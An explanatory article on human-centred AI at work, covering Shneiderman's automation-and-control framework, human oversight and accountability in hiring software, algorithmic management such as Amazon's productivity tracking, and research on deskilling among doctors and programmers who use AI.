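# Human-centred AI at work: agency, interpretability, accountability and meaningful human oversight

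## What is human-centred AI, and what does it ask for?

Human-centred AI is an agenda in research, design and public policy. Its advocates hold that AI systems should extend what people can do and stay under human control. At work, this requires four things: workers keep real agency, people can understand the systems, someone is accountable for the systems' effects, and human oversight is more than nominal.

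The term "human-centred AI" is recent. Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, searched the Scopus database of academic publications in February 2023 and found 1,657 texts that mention it, all but 18 of them from 2019 or later. At least 27 universities have a laboratory or institute that promotes the approach, and IBM, Google and Microsoft have also adopted it. The ideas behind it are older and come from people who had rather different aims.

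### Where the idea comes from

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how an operator can work a remote undersea vehicle and how much of the job a computer might take over. They listed ten levels of increasing computer control, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything and ignoring the person. Between these extremes, the computer goes from offering options to recommending one, to acting if the person approves, to acting unless the person vetoes it in time, to acting and reporting afterwards.

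Norwegian metalworkers worried instead about who decides what the computer is for. In 1970 their union began its own research with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, and *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) traces the field of that name to this work. Ehn, who took part in the projects that followed, recounts in *Scandinavian Design* that at first the researchers investigated and the union members advised, but nobody in the factories could use the findings. Local unions then picked problems from their own workplaces, and groups of members met at least twice a week to study them, with the researchers in support. The best-known results were the "data agreements", a local one in 1974 and a national one in April 1975. These required management to tell shop stewards about new computer systems before putting its decisions into effect, in language that nonspecialists could follow,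 and to give them access to the documentation.

At a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, for example, the state railway wanted a planning system, ISA-KLAR, that would divide repairs into timed steps (crawl into position, remove the cotter pin) and issue them to workers as instructions. Union representatives had seats in the project groups, but Ehn judges their influence "more or less illusory" because management and its consultants kept developing the system under cover of technical discussion. The union then ran its own investigation and demanded a halt until the two sides had an agreement, and management formally accepted the demand. Repair workers in the new planning groups proposed that everyone learn the whole job and that teams plan their own work.

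Ehn acknowledges that Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 required employers to negotiate before major changes but let them decide if the talks failed, and that the early projects had less effect than the researchers had hoped.

Human-centred design, the professional method, is also concerned with users but does not involve bargaining. The international standard ISO 9241-210, which Ryan quotes, describes an approach that makes systems "usable and useful by focusing on the users, their needs and requirements". This works well enough for a recruiter who uses hiring software, but it offers less to the applicants being assessed, who may never use the system themselves.

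### Shneiderman's two axes

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) set out the agenda's best-known framework. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had repeated the one-dimensional scale of automation in his own textbooks but came to think that it misled designers. On such a scale, designers can add automation only by giving up human control. Sheridan himself had remarked in 2000 that people took the levels more seriously than expected. American automotive engineers still grade self-driving cars on a single scale from 0 to 5.

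Shneiderman's argument starts from the observation that these are two different quantities. Automation is a matter of how much of the work the machine carries out. Control, in his examples, is a matter of whether a person can express what they want, see what the machine is doing, and change or stop it. Nothing in the meaning of the words makes one shrink as the other grows, so he draws them as two axes, which gives four regions:

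- A clock or a mousetrap has little of either.
- Riding a bicycle or playing the piano involves high control and low automation, and people like it that way, because the mastery is the point.
- Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low control, since they must act faster than anyone could intervene.
- High automation with high control is where Shneiderman wants designers to aim when a task is complex, poorly understood and variable.

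Elevators no longer need human operators, but passengers still decide everything they want to decide. A passenger presses a button, which lights up. A display shows where the car is, and the doors open at the floor she chose. Software positions several cars to suit the time of day, the doors stay shut between floors, and triply redundant safety systems hold the car even if a cable breaks. Firefighters have an override. A phone camera automates even more. It sets aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the screen previews the picture. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, the user can correct the focus by touching the friend on the screen.

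Shneiderman argues that too much automation and too much human control are both dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic anti-stall system that relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died (Taylor, 2022, *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*). A pilot with unlimited control, on the other hand, could engage reverse thrust in mid-air, so an interlock blocks it until a gauge in the landing gear detects that the plane has landed.

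The elevator and the camera are enough to disprove the idea that more automation must mean less human control. They are weaker evidence about most jobs, because their users know what they want, can see within seconds whether they have got it, and can usually fix a mistake with one more press. Shneiderman also has no way to measure either axis yet, and he lists objective measures of control and autonomy as a task for future research. His claim that both can be high is about what good designers can achieve, and he supports it with well-chosen examples.

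### Control takes attention

A critic could still object that people control only what they have time to look at. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer has twelve minutes for each recommendation if there are 40, but only thirty seconds if there are 960, even though she can still reject any of them. Human control and automation are separate axes by definition, but limited time links them in practice. A person who seldom has to intervene also finds it hard to stay alert and may lose the skill she would need when the automation fails. Shneiderman acknowledges that deskilling and vigilance are among the questions that remain difficult.

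Shneiderman's reply is clearest in his example of a hospital pain-relief pump. The patient squeezes a trigger for more medicine. In the design he favours, software works out a suitable dose from patient and disease data, and limits in the pump prevent an overdose. Nobody watches each pump, but a control centre monitors hundreds of them, deals with failures, reviews the audit trails (the logs of what each machine did) and collects data for the next generation of the device. People therefore exercise control before the pump is used, by setting its limits, and afterwards, by studying its logs, as well as during use. Further checks apply beyond the hospital. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, sets out the four levels of Shneiderman's scheme: sound engineering in the team, a safety culture in the organisation, external certification across the industry, and government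 regulation.

This is a good answer for pumps, because it replaces one person's constant attention with an organisation's occasional attention, which is much easier to supply. But it depends on failures appearing in the record, as an overdose does. If hiring software ranks a strong applicant 900th, nobody interviews her, so nobody learns that the ranking was wrong and nothing unusual appears in the log. Someone has to look for errors in decisions of that kind, so attention becomes scarce again. The approach also gives more control to the organisation than to the individual worker, who may have no say in where the control centre sets the limits.

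### The four commitments in one case

Policymakers were already using much the same vocabulary a year before Shneiderman's paper. An expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and received more than 500 comments on its draft. The guidelines set seven requirements, including human agency and oversight, transparency, and accountability. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also published AI principles that year. According to Ryan, human-centredness is one of their core components, and more than 50 countries have adopted them. Neither document binds employers, but binding rules came later, above all the EU AI Act.

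An employer with 2,000 applications for 20 jobs might buy software that scores and ranks them, then have a recruiter read the top 100. The company that built the software is the provider, and the employer using it is the deployer. The provider knows how the system works and the deployer sees how it affects people, but each may lack the other's knowledge.

Workers can have three roles in relation to a system like this. The recruiter is a user, because the ranking helps her do her job. The applicants are managed people, because the software assesses them now and similar software may assign their shifts or score their output once they are hired. A colleague who checks the rejections before they go out is a reviewer. These roles can overlap, as when a recruiter uses the ranking while her employer tracks her speed with software, which makes her both a user and a managed person.

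Suppose the software ranks an applicant near the bottom and the recruiter thinks that is a mistake. *Human agency* is the recruiter's capacity to make and act on her own judgements at work. It requires discretion (permission to depart from the ranking), skill (enough practice at reading applications to form a judgement) and a say in the rules, such as whether a gap in employment should count against anyone. The applicant can do less, and what she can do depends on knowing that software ranked her and having some way to contest the result.

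Whether the recruiter can use her discretion sensibly depends on *interpretability*, the degree to which a person can understand why a system produces its output. If she learns that a four-year career gap lowered the score, and reads in the covering letter that the applicant was nursing a parent, she has a reason to overrule the software. If she sees only a score of 31, she can only defer to the software or guess. Even an explanation is useless if her employer forbids her to look beyond the top 100.

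*Human oversight* means that people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system before, during or after its use. Here, that is the reviewer's job. He needs interpretability to give him some grounds for suspecting an error, and agency, the freedom to act on those grounds. Without both, his signature is a nominal review, which exists on paper but does not affect the decision. Meaningful oversight has even stricter conditions.

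*Accountability* means having to explain and justify conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. If the applicant takes the employer to a tribunal, the employer has to give its reasons, which it cannot do if nobody understands the ranking or kept a record of the checks. The prospect of that hearing is also a major reason for an employer to pay for the reviewer's hours. A worse possible outcome is that the recruiter takes the blame for a ranking that she could not understand and had no permission to change.

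Oversight can be closer or more distant, and the European expert group distinguished three arrangements:

- With a human *in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The recruiter approves each rejection.
- With a human *on the loop*, people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it as it runs. A manager might watch the share of older applicants who get through, and step in when it drops.
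- A human *in command* oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

Closer human oversight is not always better. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, cautions that in many cases a human in the loop is neither possible nor necessarily desirable. For example, a recruiter who had to approve about 1,980 rejections would soon go back to spending thirty seconds on each.

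### How vague is the label?

Many people use the phrase "human-centred AI" without meaning agency, interpretability, accountability and meaningful human oversight. Capel and Brereton (2023) reviewed the peer-reviewed research that uses "human-centered artificial intelligence", "human-centered machine learning" or a variant, and reported "considerable ambiguity" about what it means to frame, design and evaluate such systems. They mapped the established clusters of work and two emerging areas, interaction with AI and ethical AI, and proposed a new definition.

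In *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, Pyae (2025) still found no consensus on a definition of human-centred AI. Pyae proposes a hierarchy of 26 attributes, which AI practitioners helped to validate. It puts ethical foundations such as fairness and transparency in one tier and usability in another. The hierarchy helps designers who have to choose between desirable attributes, but 26 is still a lot to hold a product to.

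Xu's reply is more practical. With a colleague, Xu separates four levels at which someone has to act: the individual system, the organisation, the wider ecosystem of systems, and society. This adds an "organization-in-the-loop" to the human in the loop, meaning that the design should cover the employer's own structures as well as the person at the screen. A companion method turns broad principles into design guidelines and then into requirements for a particular product. Unlike the wish to empower people, these requirements are specific enough to test a product against.

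Some critics of human-centred AI object to how it treats power, and sharper definitions will not satisfy them. *Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) argues that writers on the subject treat empowerment as a gift from above, to people who have supposedly already given up the choice to refuse. Ryan disputes the assumption that more human control will reduce harmful bias, and recruiters did have biases long before they had software. Even Taylor, a roboticist who likes much of Shneiderman's later book, wanted more in it on how to involve users beyond interviewing them, and notes that the approach takes staff and time that many organisations lack. The Örebro repair workers had a similar problem with power. Their union had seats in the project groups from the start, but got little out of them until it demanded that the project stop.

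## What happens to workers' discretion when software manages them?

The planning system at Örebro would have told repair workers what to do and how long to take. Software can now also time the work, score workers and issue warnings. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers, wholly or partly in place of a manager. Some of this software uses AI, but the term also covers simple rules, such as one that triggers a warning after 30 idle minutes.

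### From the scanner to the dismissal

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on software in workplaces and sorts employers' uses of it into six mechanisms. There are two for each of the ways managers control work in Richard Edwards's 1979 account: directing, evaluating and disciplining people. Most of the other mechanisms depend on data from evaluation.

*Recording* means collecting detailed data on work, often as it happens. In one large warehouse, a handheld scanner program logged when workers were late or searched a bin that did not hold the right item. *Rating* turns such data into a score or a ranking. The warehouse program scored each worker and alerted a manager to redirect any worker whose score stayed too low. Some scores also include people's opinions. One company combined ratings from managers, colleagues and clients with data on budgets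 and deadlines, and gave contractors with higher scores better access to new projects.

Employers use software to direct work by *recommending* and *restricting*. Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers answer texts from people in crisis, used machine learning to decide which messages were urgent. The word "ibuprofen" was a far stronger sign than "suicide" that someone needed emergency help. Once the software moved such messages up the queue, the response time for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39. Recommendations worked less well at a telecommunications company, where software suggested customers to salespeople without showing why, and its suggestions often conflicted with their own judgement. Their pay depended on commission, so they only pretended to follow the recommendations, and the company eventually fired many of them. Restricting leaves workers less choice than recommending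 does. Uber, for example, did not show drivers a passenger's destination until they had accepted the ride, which made it hard to judge whether the trip was worth taking.

Software disciplines workers by *rewarding* and *replacing* them. Online labour platforms give more work to people who accept the software's assignments, and some automatically remove anyone whose rating falls below a set level. The EU's Platform Work Directive now regulates such automatic removals.

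The mechanisms are stronger when combined. A salesperson who may ignore recommendations still has discretion, but she will use it less if the software records each time she ignores one and her manager reads the record.

### How common is it?

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The managers reported which of 15 tools their firms used. Four of the tools instruct workers (by allocating shifts, for instance), seven monitor them (their speed, their location, the tone of their calls) and four evaluate them. In the United States, 90% of managers reported at least one tool, compared with 81% in France, 78% in Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more. Among European firms, 69% use the software to instruct workers,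 67% to monitor them and only 35% to evaluate them. Across all six countries, only 14% use tools that penalise poor performance.

Surveys of workers produce much lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) surveyed workers in every EU country in 2024 and 2025 and published the results in *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* gives the number of respondents as 70,316. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, uses interviews from 2024. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) covers 1,273 US workers.

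| Survey of workers | Software sets hours or shifts | Software allocates tasks | Software monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRC, EU | 24% | 21% | 37% (working hours) |
| Eurofound, EU employees | 10% | 18% | 19% (performance) |
| Equitable Growth, US | 34% | 32% | 37% (productivity) |

Much of the gap between managers' and workers' answers comes from what each survey counts. If a firm with 1,000 staff uses software to schedule its 100 warehouse pickers, its manager can truthfully answer yes, but only a tenth of its workers can. The OECD's definition is also broad enough to include tools that collect data on workers without processing it.

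Workers may also not know that software is monitoring them. American employers mostly have no duty to tell them, and in a separate 2025 survey of American workers, 17% of employees were unsure whether technology monitored their performance. Others may suspect monitoring that does not exist. Managers may not know about every tool, or may not consider a tool from the point of view of the person it measures.

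Even surveys of workers disagree. For working hours, the JRC's figure is 24% and Eurofound's is 10%. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector* (2026) counts anyone who says that a computer program does the task to a large extent or to some extent. Small differences in wording can change the results a lot when people are unsure what the program does. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) also notes inconsistent measurement, and adds that most current tools assist managers rather than fully automating their decisions. We can safely conclude that algorithmic management has spread well beyond platforms like Uber, but no single percentage is very reliable.

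### The Amazon warehouse in Baltimore

A worker dismissed from Amazon's Baltimore warehouse complained that the real reason was legally protected activity. In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote about the case to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles complaints about workers' rights to organise. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) made the letter public the following April.

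A lawyer wrote that Amazon's software tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within 12 months led to a termination notice. From August 2017 to September 2018, one Amazon warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers, roughly 10% of its workforce, for inefficiency, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*.

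The software also counted "time off task", time when a worker scanned no packages. Under internal guidance from Amazon (2023), a worker gets a first written warning for accumulating 30 to 59 minutes of it for the first time in 12 months, and a final written warning for 60 to 119 minutes in a single day. Before a final warning or a dismissal, the manager must involve human resources and have the worker write a statement.

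Amazon publicly replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminates employees. It said its outside lawyer had made a mistake and that it was correcting the record with the board, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. Supervisors could override the process. The company also offered retraining to the slowest 5% of workers and said that terminations had fallen over the previous two years, according to Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year*.

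The lawyer's letter supports part of this reply, because it shows that people did intervene. According to the NZ Herald, which quotes the letter, the worker who complained received three termination notices. The worker appealed against the first and was retrained instead. The second came around Prime Day, Amazon's big annual sale, and the company let it expire because the warehouse was too busy to lose a worker. The third ended the worker's employment.

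But the letter let managers override a notice only if someone had applied a policy incorrectly, and it gave them no control over production rates. A supervisor could therefore correct a miscount, but she had no grounds under the letter to stop a dismissal that seemed unfair if the count was right. Managers had more discretion over time off task, since they could cancel a warning if the worker's explanation satisfied them. Amazon's replies did not include the override rate, the share of notices that supervisors cancelled, which one would need to judge how much the power to override meant in practice.

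Amazon softened one of the rules in June 2021 by averaging time off task over a longer period. Amazon's *Update on our vision to be Earth's best employer* describes the aim as getting "more signal and less noise". Dave Clark, an executive, said the measure was mainly for finding faulty tools and only secondarily for finding slow workers, according to Insurance Journal (2021). By then, regulators in Washington State had found a "direct connection" between musculoskeletal disorders at another warehouse and Amazon's monitoring and discipline, though a judge later cleared the company.

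### What employers gain

Shortly before being dismissed, the Baltimore worker had complained to human resources about a rude manager who made false accusations about the worker's rate and time off task. Amazon's lawyer answered that this manager could not change production rates and that the criteria for a warning were "entirely objective". The employers' best argument for such rigid rules is that they stop a hostile supervisor from inventing a target, even though they also stop a kind one from making an exception.

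Some research suggests that software can help workers get fairer treatment. Kellogg and colleagues cite a study in which employers that used software to help settle disputes met more of the criteria for due process than employers that relied on personal relationships. They also cite evidence that clients on online labour platforms at first discriminated against workers from poorer countries, but that data on the quality of their work eventually allowed these workers to overcome the discrimination.

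In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said that the software improved their decisions, because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the study behind the OECD's summary, found that managers also reported greater satisfaction with their own jobs. The 60% figure reflects only managers' opinions of their own decisions. Managers also disagree about how the tools affect favouritism. American managers commonly think that the tools reduce bias, while managers in Europe and Japan are more likely to see no effect or an increase.

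Nearly two-thirds of the managers who use the tools have at least one worry about them. The most common, at 28%, is that nobody knows who is accountable for a wrong decision. Workers' health is a concern for 27%, and the same share cannot follow the software's logic, which makes it hard for them to explain a bad score to the worker who received it.

Consistency is a benefit, but a rule applied consistently can still be unfair. Suppose every picker must handle 100 items an hour, and one of them spends the week in the aisle with the heavy boxes. The software holds her to the same target as everyone else, so she gets a warning when she misses it.

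### What workers lose

Workers' accounts suggest that some, but not all, kinds of management software reduce their discretion. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed the JRC's survey and found that workers under algorithmic management report less autonomy, less freedom to take breaks and more stress. The link was strongest where software directs how people carry out tasks and how fast. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) found that some combinations of monitoring and algorithmic management make no significant difference to working conditions. Workers subject to the full set of these practices generally have worse conditions, but they make up only 2% of EU workers.

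If managers gain autonomy while workers lose it, some discretion has probably moved from workers to the managers who read the scores. The Baltimore case suggests that it can also move above those managers, to whoever sets the rates.

Among American workers who said that software monitored their productivity all the time, 46% told Equitable Growth that they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 15% of those who reported no such monitoring. About 9% of the constantly monitored workers had been injured at work in the past year, compared with 4% of the unmonitored group. Monitoring had no apparent link with poor health among workers who thought it was meant to protect their safety or improve their performance, but the link was much stronger among those who thought it was meant to discipline them.

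These findings do not show that the software caused the harm. Employers have most reason to monitor jobs that are already fast and tightly timed, so the pace may have led them to adopt the software. Equitable Growth adjusted for differences between workers and workplaces, and the pattern remained. But a harsh employer may both buy monitoring software and set very demanding targets, and harshness is difficult to adjust for. The finding about the purpose of monitoring has a similar weakness, since a worker who has just received a warning is more likely to think that monitoring is for discipline.

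Eurofound's results are also a reason not to treat all the tools alike. In jobs whose demands already exceed the support available, automated performance monitoring is associated with extra exhaustion and work-family conflict, while automated scheduling is, if anything, associated with slightly less harm.

### Does it help if workers have a say?

Employers can choose how to use these systems, which gives workers something to bargain over. Kellogg and colleagues describe platforms that offered similar small online tasks but managed people differently. Amazon Mechanical Turk let workers compete freely for tasks, which kept them constantly on call. CloudFactory controlled workers' throughput more like an assembly line but let them choose their hours more freely. Amazon reportedly does not use automatic termination notices in Australia.

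Workers' legal power over such choices varies widely. A 2002 EU directive provides for employers to inform and consult workers' representatives on decisions that affect how work is organised, but employers can still go ahead after consulting them. Germany's Works Constitution Act goes further. Under section 87, a works council elected by a workplace's employees has a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor behaviour or performance, which means the employer needs its agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021 the council has also had a right to call in an expert when it must assess an AI system. These rights help only where employees have elected a council.

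American unions have to win comparable rights contract by contract. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) draws on an early 2025 survey of 1,634 union members about their contracts. About 38% reported at least one clause on automated management or surveillance. The most common clauses require the employer to notify workers, and the rarest let workers see the data. Other clauses limit what the employer may collect, or let workers correct the data and dispute decisions based on it. In Baltimore, a right to dispute decisions could have mattered more than notice, since the workers there presumably knew that Amazon was tracking their work.

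Participatory design involves workers earlier, while the system can still change. In a warehouse, pickers might help decide whether time spent waiting for a broken scanner counts as time off task. A works council or union can demand a say in such decisions, but it has to know the work and the software well enough to spot the problem. Kellogg and colleagues cite several studies in which firms benefited from involving workers when they introduced new technology, though these mostly concern earlier technologies.

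The most direct comparison of workplaces is *Computer in command* (Jensen and Nørgaard, 2024), a survey of more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. On average, algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, more stress and less trust. Where employees had a lot of influence and management made its decisions openly, these differences were much smaller, and some disappeared. But labour movement organisations ran the survey, and it compares workplaces at one point in time, so it can't establish that influence and openness caused the smaller differences. Good employers may both listen to their staff and use software gently, and contented workers may give their employer more credit for listening. Jensen and Nørgaard also think that influence is not enough, because sufficiently intensive surveillance does harm even where workers have influence.

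*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) finds harms to workers almost exclusively in central and eastern EU countries, with generally neutral results in the west. It attributes the difference to western labour market institutions that protect workers. This is plausible, but the two groups of countries also differ in their industries, wages and management, and the study did not test whether changing the institutions would change the results.

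Unions do not necessarily reduce monitoring. In Equitable Growth's earlier survey, 85% of unionised American workers reported being monitored, compared with 64% of others. Either their employers monitor more or their unions tell them more about it. Unionised workers were also much more likely to say that the technology protected their health and safety (65% against 37%), so bargaining may change what employers use it for. To establish that, researchers would need to follow the same workplaces before and after a union agreement, ideally alongside similar workplaces without one.

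Almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey say they consult workers or their representatives about algorithmic management, but critics doubt that much of this consultation is real. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Euronews (2025) that many workplaces introduce new algorithms or metrics "without informing trade unions", and that many unions lack the expertise to respond. Fewer than half of the Finnish workers in the Nordic survey were satisfied with what their employer told them or felt able to influence decisions about algorithms. In the American survey of union members, most said they had no meaningful input into technology at work, and over 40% did not know whether their contract covered these tools.

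These answers can all be honest. A manager who presents a finished system at a staff meeting may call that consultation, while the staff remember only being told about it. A better survey would ask managers to name a system they had changed or dropped because workers objected.

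## What does using AI do to workers' own judgement and skill?

Warehouse pickers cannot switch off the software that times them, but programmers and doctors who use AI as a tool can usually ignore its suggestions, so they keep their discretion. That discretion is of little use without skill, though, and people mostly gain and keep skill by doing the kind of work that AI now does for them.

### How much of the work do people want to keep?

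Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about AI agents, systems that carry out a task of many steps with little human direction between steps. To compare the answers they devised the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

- **H1:** the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** the agent needs a little human input to perform at its best.
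- **H3:** the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

A higher level is not better in itself, and plenty of people would happily leave their expense claims at H1.

Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated tasks they knew. For each task, they rated how much they would like AI to do the whole task for them and how much collaboration with the AI it would need. Separately, 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated what was feasible for the same 844 tasks.

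The two groups chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% and a lower one for the remaining quarter. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 occupations, while the experts placed 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Workers still favoured automation for 46.1% of tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, they favoured it for only 17.1%.

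The disagreement is hard to interpret because Shao and colleagues treat the workers' answers as the level of involvement they want, but the question asked how much collaboration a task would *need*. Someone who chose H4 may have wanted to stay involved, or may have doubted that AI could do the task. The experts were also judging the systems of early 2025, and their rating of mathematicians as mainly H5, for example, is already out of date. If workers' wishes have stayed the same while AI has improved, the gap is now wider.

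### When the tool starts deciding

The AI systems that employers install may differ from the ones workers want. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers who regularly used AI or other decision software. It calls these systems "agentic" because they influence the work, so the term covers much simpler software than the agents in Shao's survey. The systems had three roles.

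Six doctors used software as an *assistant*. It suggested diagnoses or flagged possible abnormalities, and the doctors made the decisions. They wanted to know when it was likely to be wrong, such as when a scan did not resemble its training data. Experienced doctors wanted brief signals, while trainees needed fuller reasoning to learn from, but the software gave everyone the same information. One doctor had found such tools too opaque to help her as a trainee, and learned to use them only after developing her judgement in other ways.

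For five bank workers, the software was an *arbiter* that approved or refused loans, and they told customers the outcome. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one said. They wanted explanations they could pass on to customers, such as what to change before applying again. They also wanted a way to correct decisions that ignored special circumstances, such as a bankruptcy after a natural disaster.

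In the other five jobs, the software acted as a *manager*, assigning shifts and stations or making recommendations that staff were expected to follow. A recruiting director could still reject a recommendation, but said any other choice "feels like the decision that needs defending". A crew member at a chain missed talking to managers and colleagues, which had also been a way to learn the job.

The bank workers still answer for outcomes that the software now decides, which Lee, Lee and Mutlu call an *accountability-authority asymmetry*. The study cannot separate the effect of the software's role from that of the industry, because all the assistants were in healthcare and all the arbiters in finance. The recruiting director's case is still a warning that a tool can become a manager without any change to the software, once colleagues expect people to agree with it.

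### Bainbridge's ironies

The doctors' final say is valuable only while they can still reach a decision without the software. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why operators of automated industrial plants might lose this kind of ability.

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. By then something has already gone wrong, so taking over requires more skill than usual, yet the operator's skills have faded from lack of use. A practised operator brings a process to a new operating level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, and then cannot tell whether the fault is in the plant or her own handling. Her knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching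 is a poor substitute for practice because this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. If the computer also weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

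Bainbridge also predicted that an automated plant could run safely for years and get into trouble only when its first operators retired. Those operators had previously run plants manually, and the automated plants depended on skills that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would so rarely have to step in.

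Some lost skills don't matter. Few accountants need to add long columns by hand, and an office worker who has forgotten something can often look it up, but an operator with a failing reactor cannot. Bainbridge's argument applies where someone still depends on the skill. It implies that experienced people will become less skilled and that beginners will not become good, and researchers have begun to test both predictions with AI.

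### Do experienced workers lose skill?

Colonoscopy is a convenient way to test whether AI affects doctors' skill, because clinics can count how often doctors find adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The software was on only some days, so the same 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, kept doing some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations in the three months after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

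The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods, and other things may have changed between them. For example, the later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what they found. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

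It would also be odd if three months were enough for doctors to lose a skill they had practised for 28 years. They may instead have changed how they watch the screen. Zhou cites an experiment in which viewers' eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when detection software was on. A habit of waiting for the software to point something out would still harm patients when the software was off, but doctors could presumably unlearn it.

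A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases, with no significant change. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell back to 36.3%, which after adjustment was no different from their starting rate. Using the software apparently neither improved nor reduced their own skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. But experience gained during the study could have hidden a loss of skill,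 and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. So far, the evidence that AI makes experienced clinicians less skilled comes mainly from that study's before-and-after comparison.

### Do beginners still learn?

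The evidence about learners is stronger, because it includes a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution, but they did not complete the tasks significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026).

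The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think programmers learned much of what they did from dealing with errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what caused them, compared with one error for the typical programmer with AI.

From recordings of the AI group, they identified six ways of using the assistant:

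| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
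| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who asked for explanations or worked out the code themselves learned about as much as those without AI, and took only a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything. More effort did not always help, since the slowest group learned least and people who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it. These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result because the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach. A curious programmer, for example, may both ask more questions and do better on quizzes.

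The trial's main weakness is that it only measured what people knew within about an hour. They also had little reason to learn, since they were paid a flat fee and told to work fast. Someone who needed Trio for her job might go back and study it. On the other hand, the assistant was a 2024 chatbot that people had to ask for help. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers who supervise agents to learn even less, because agents leave them less to do.

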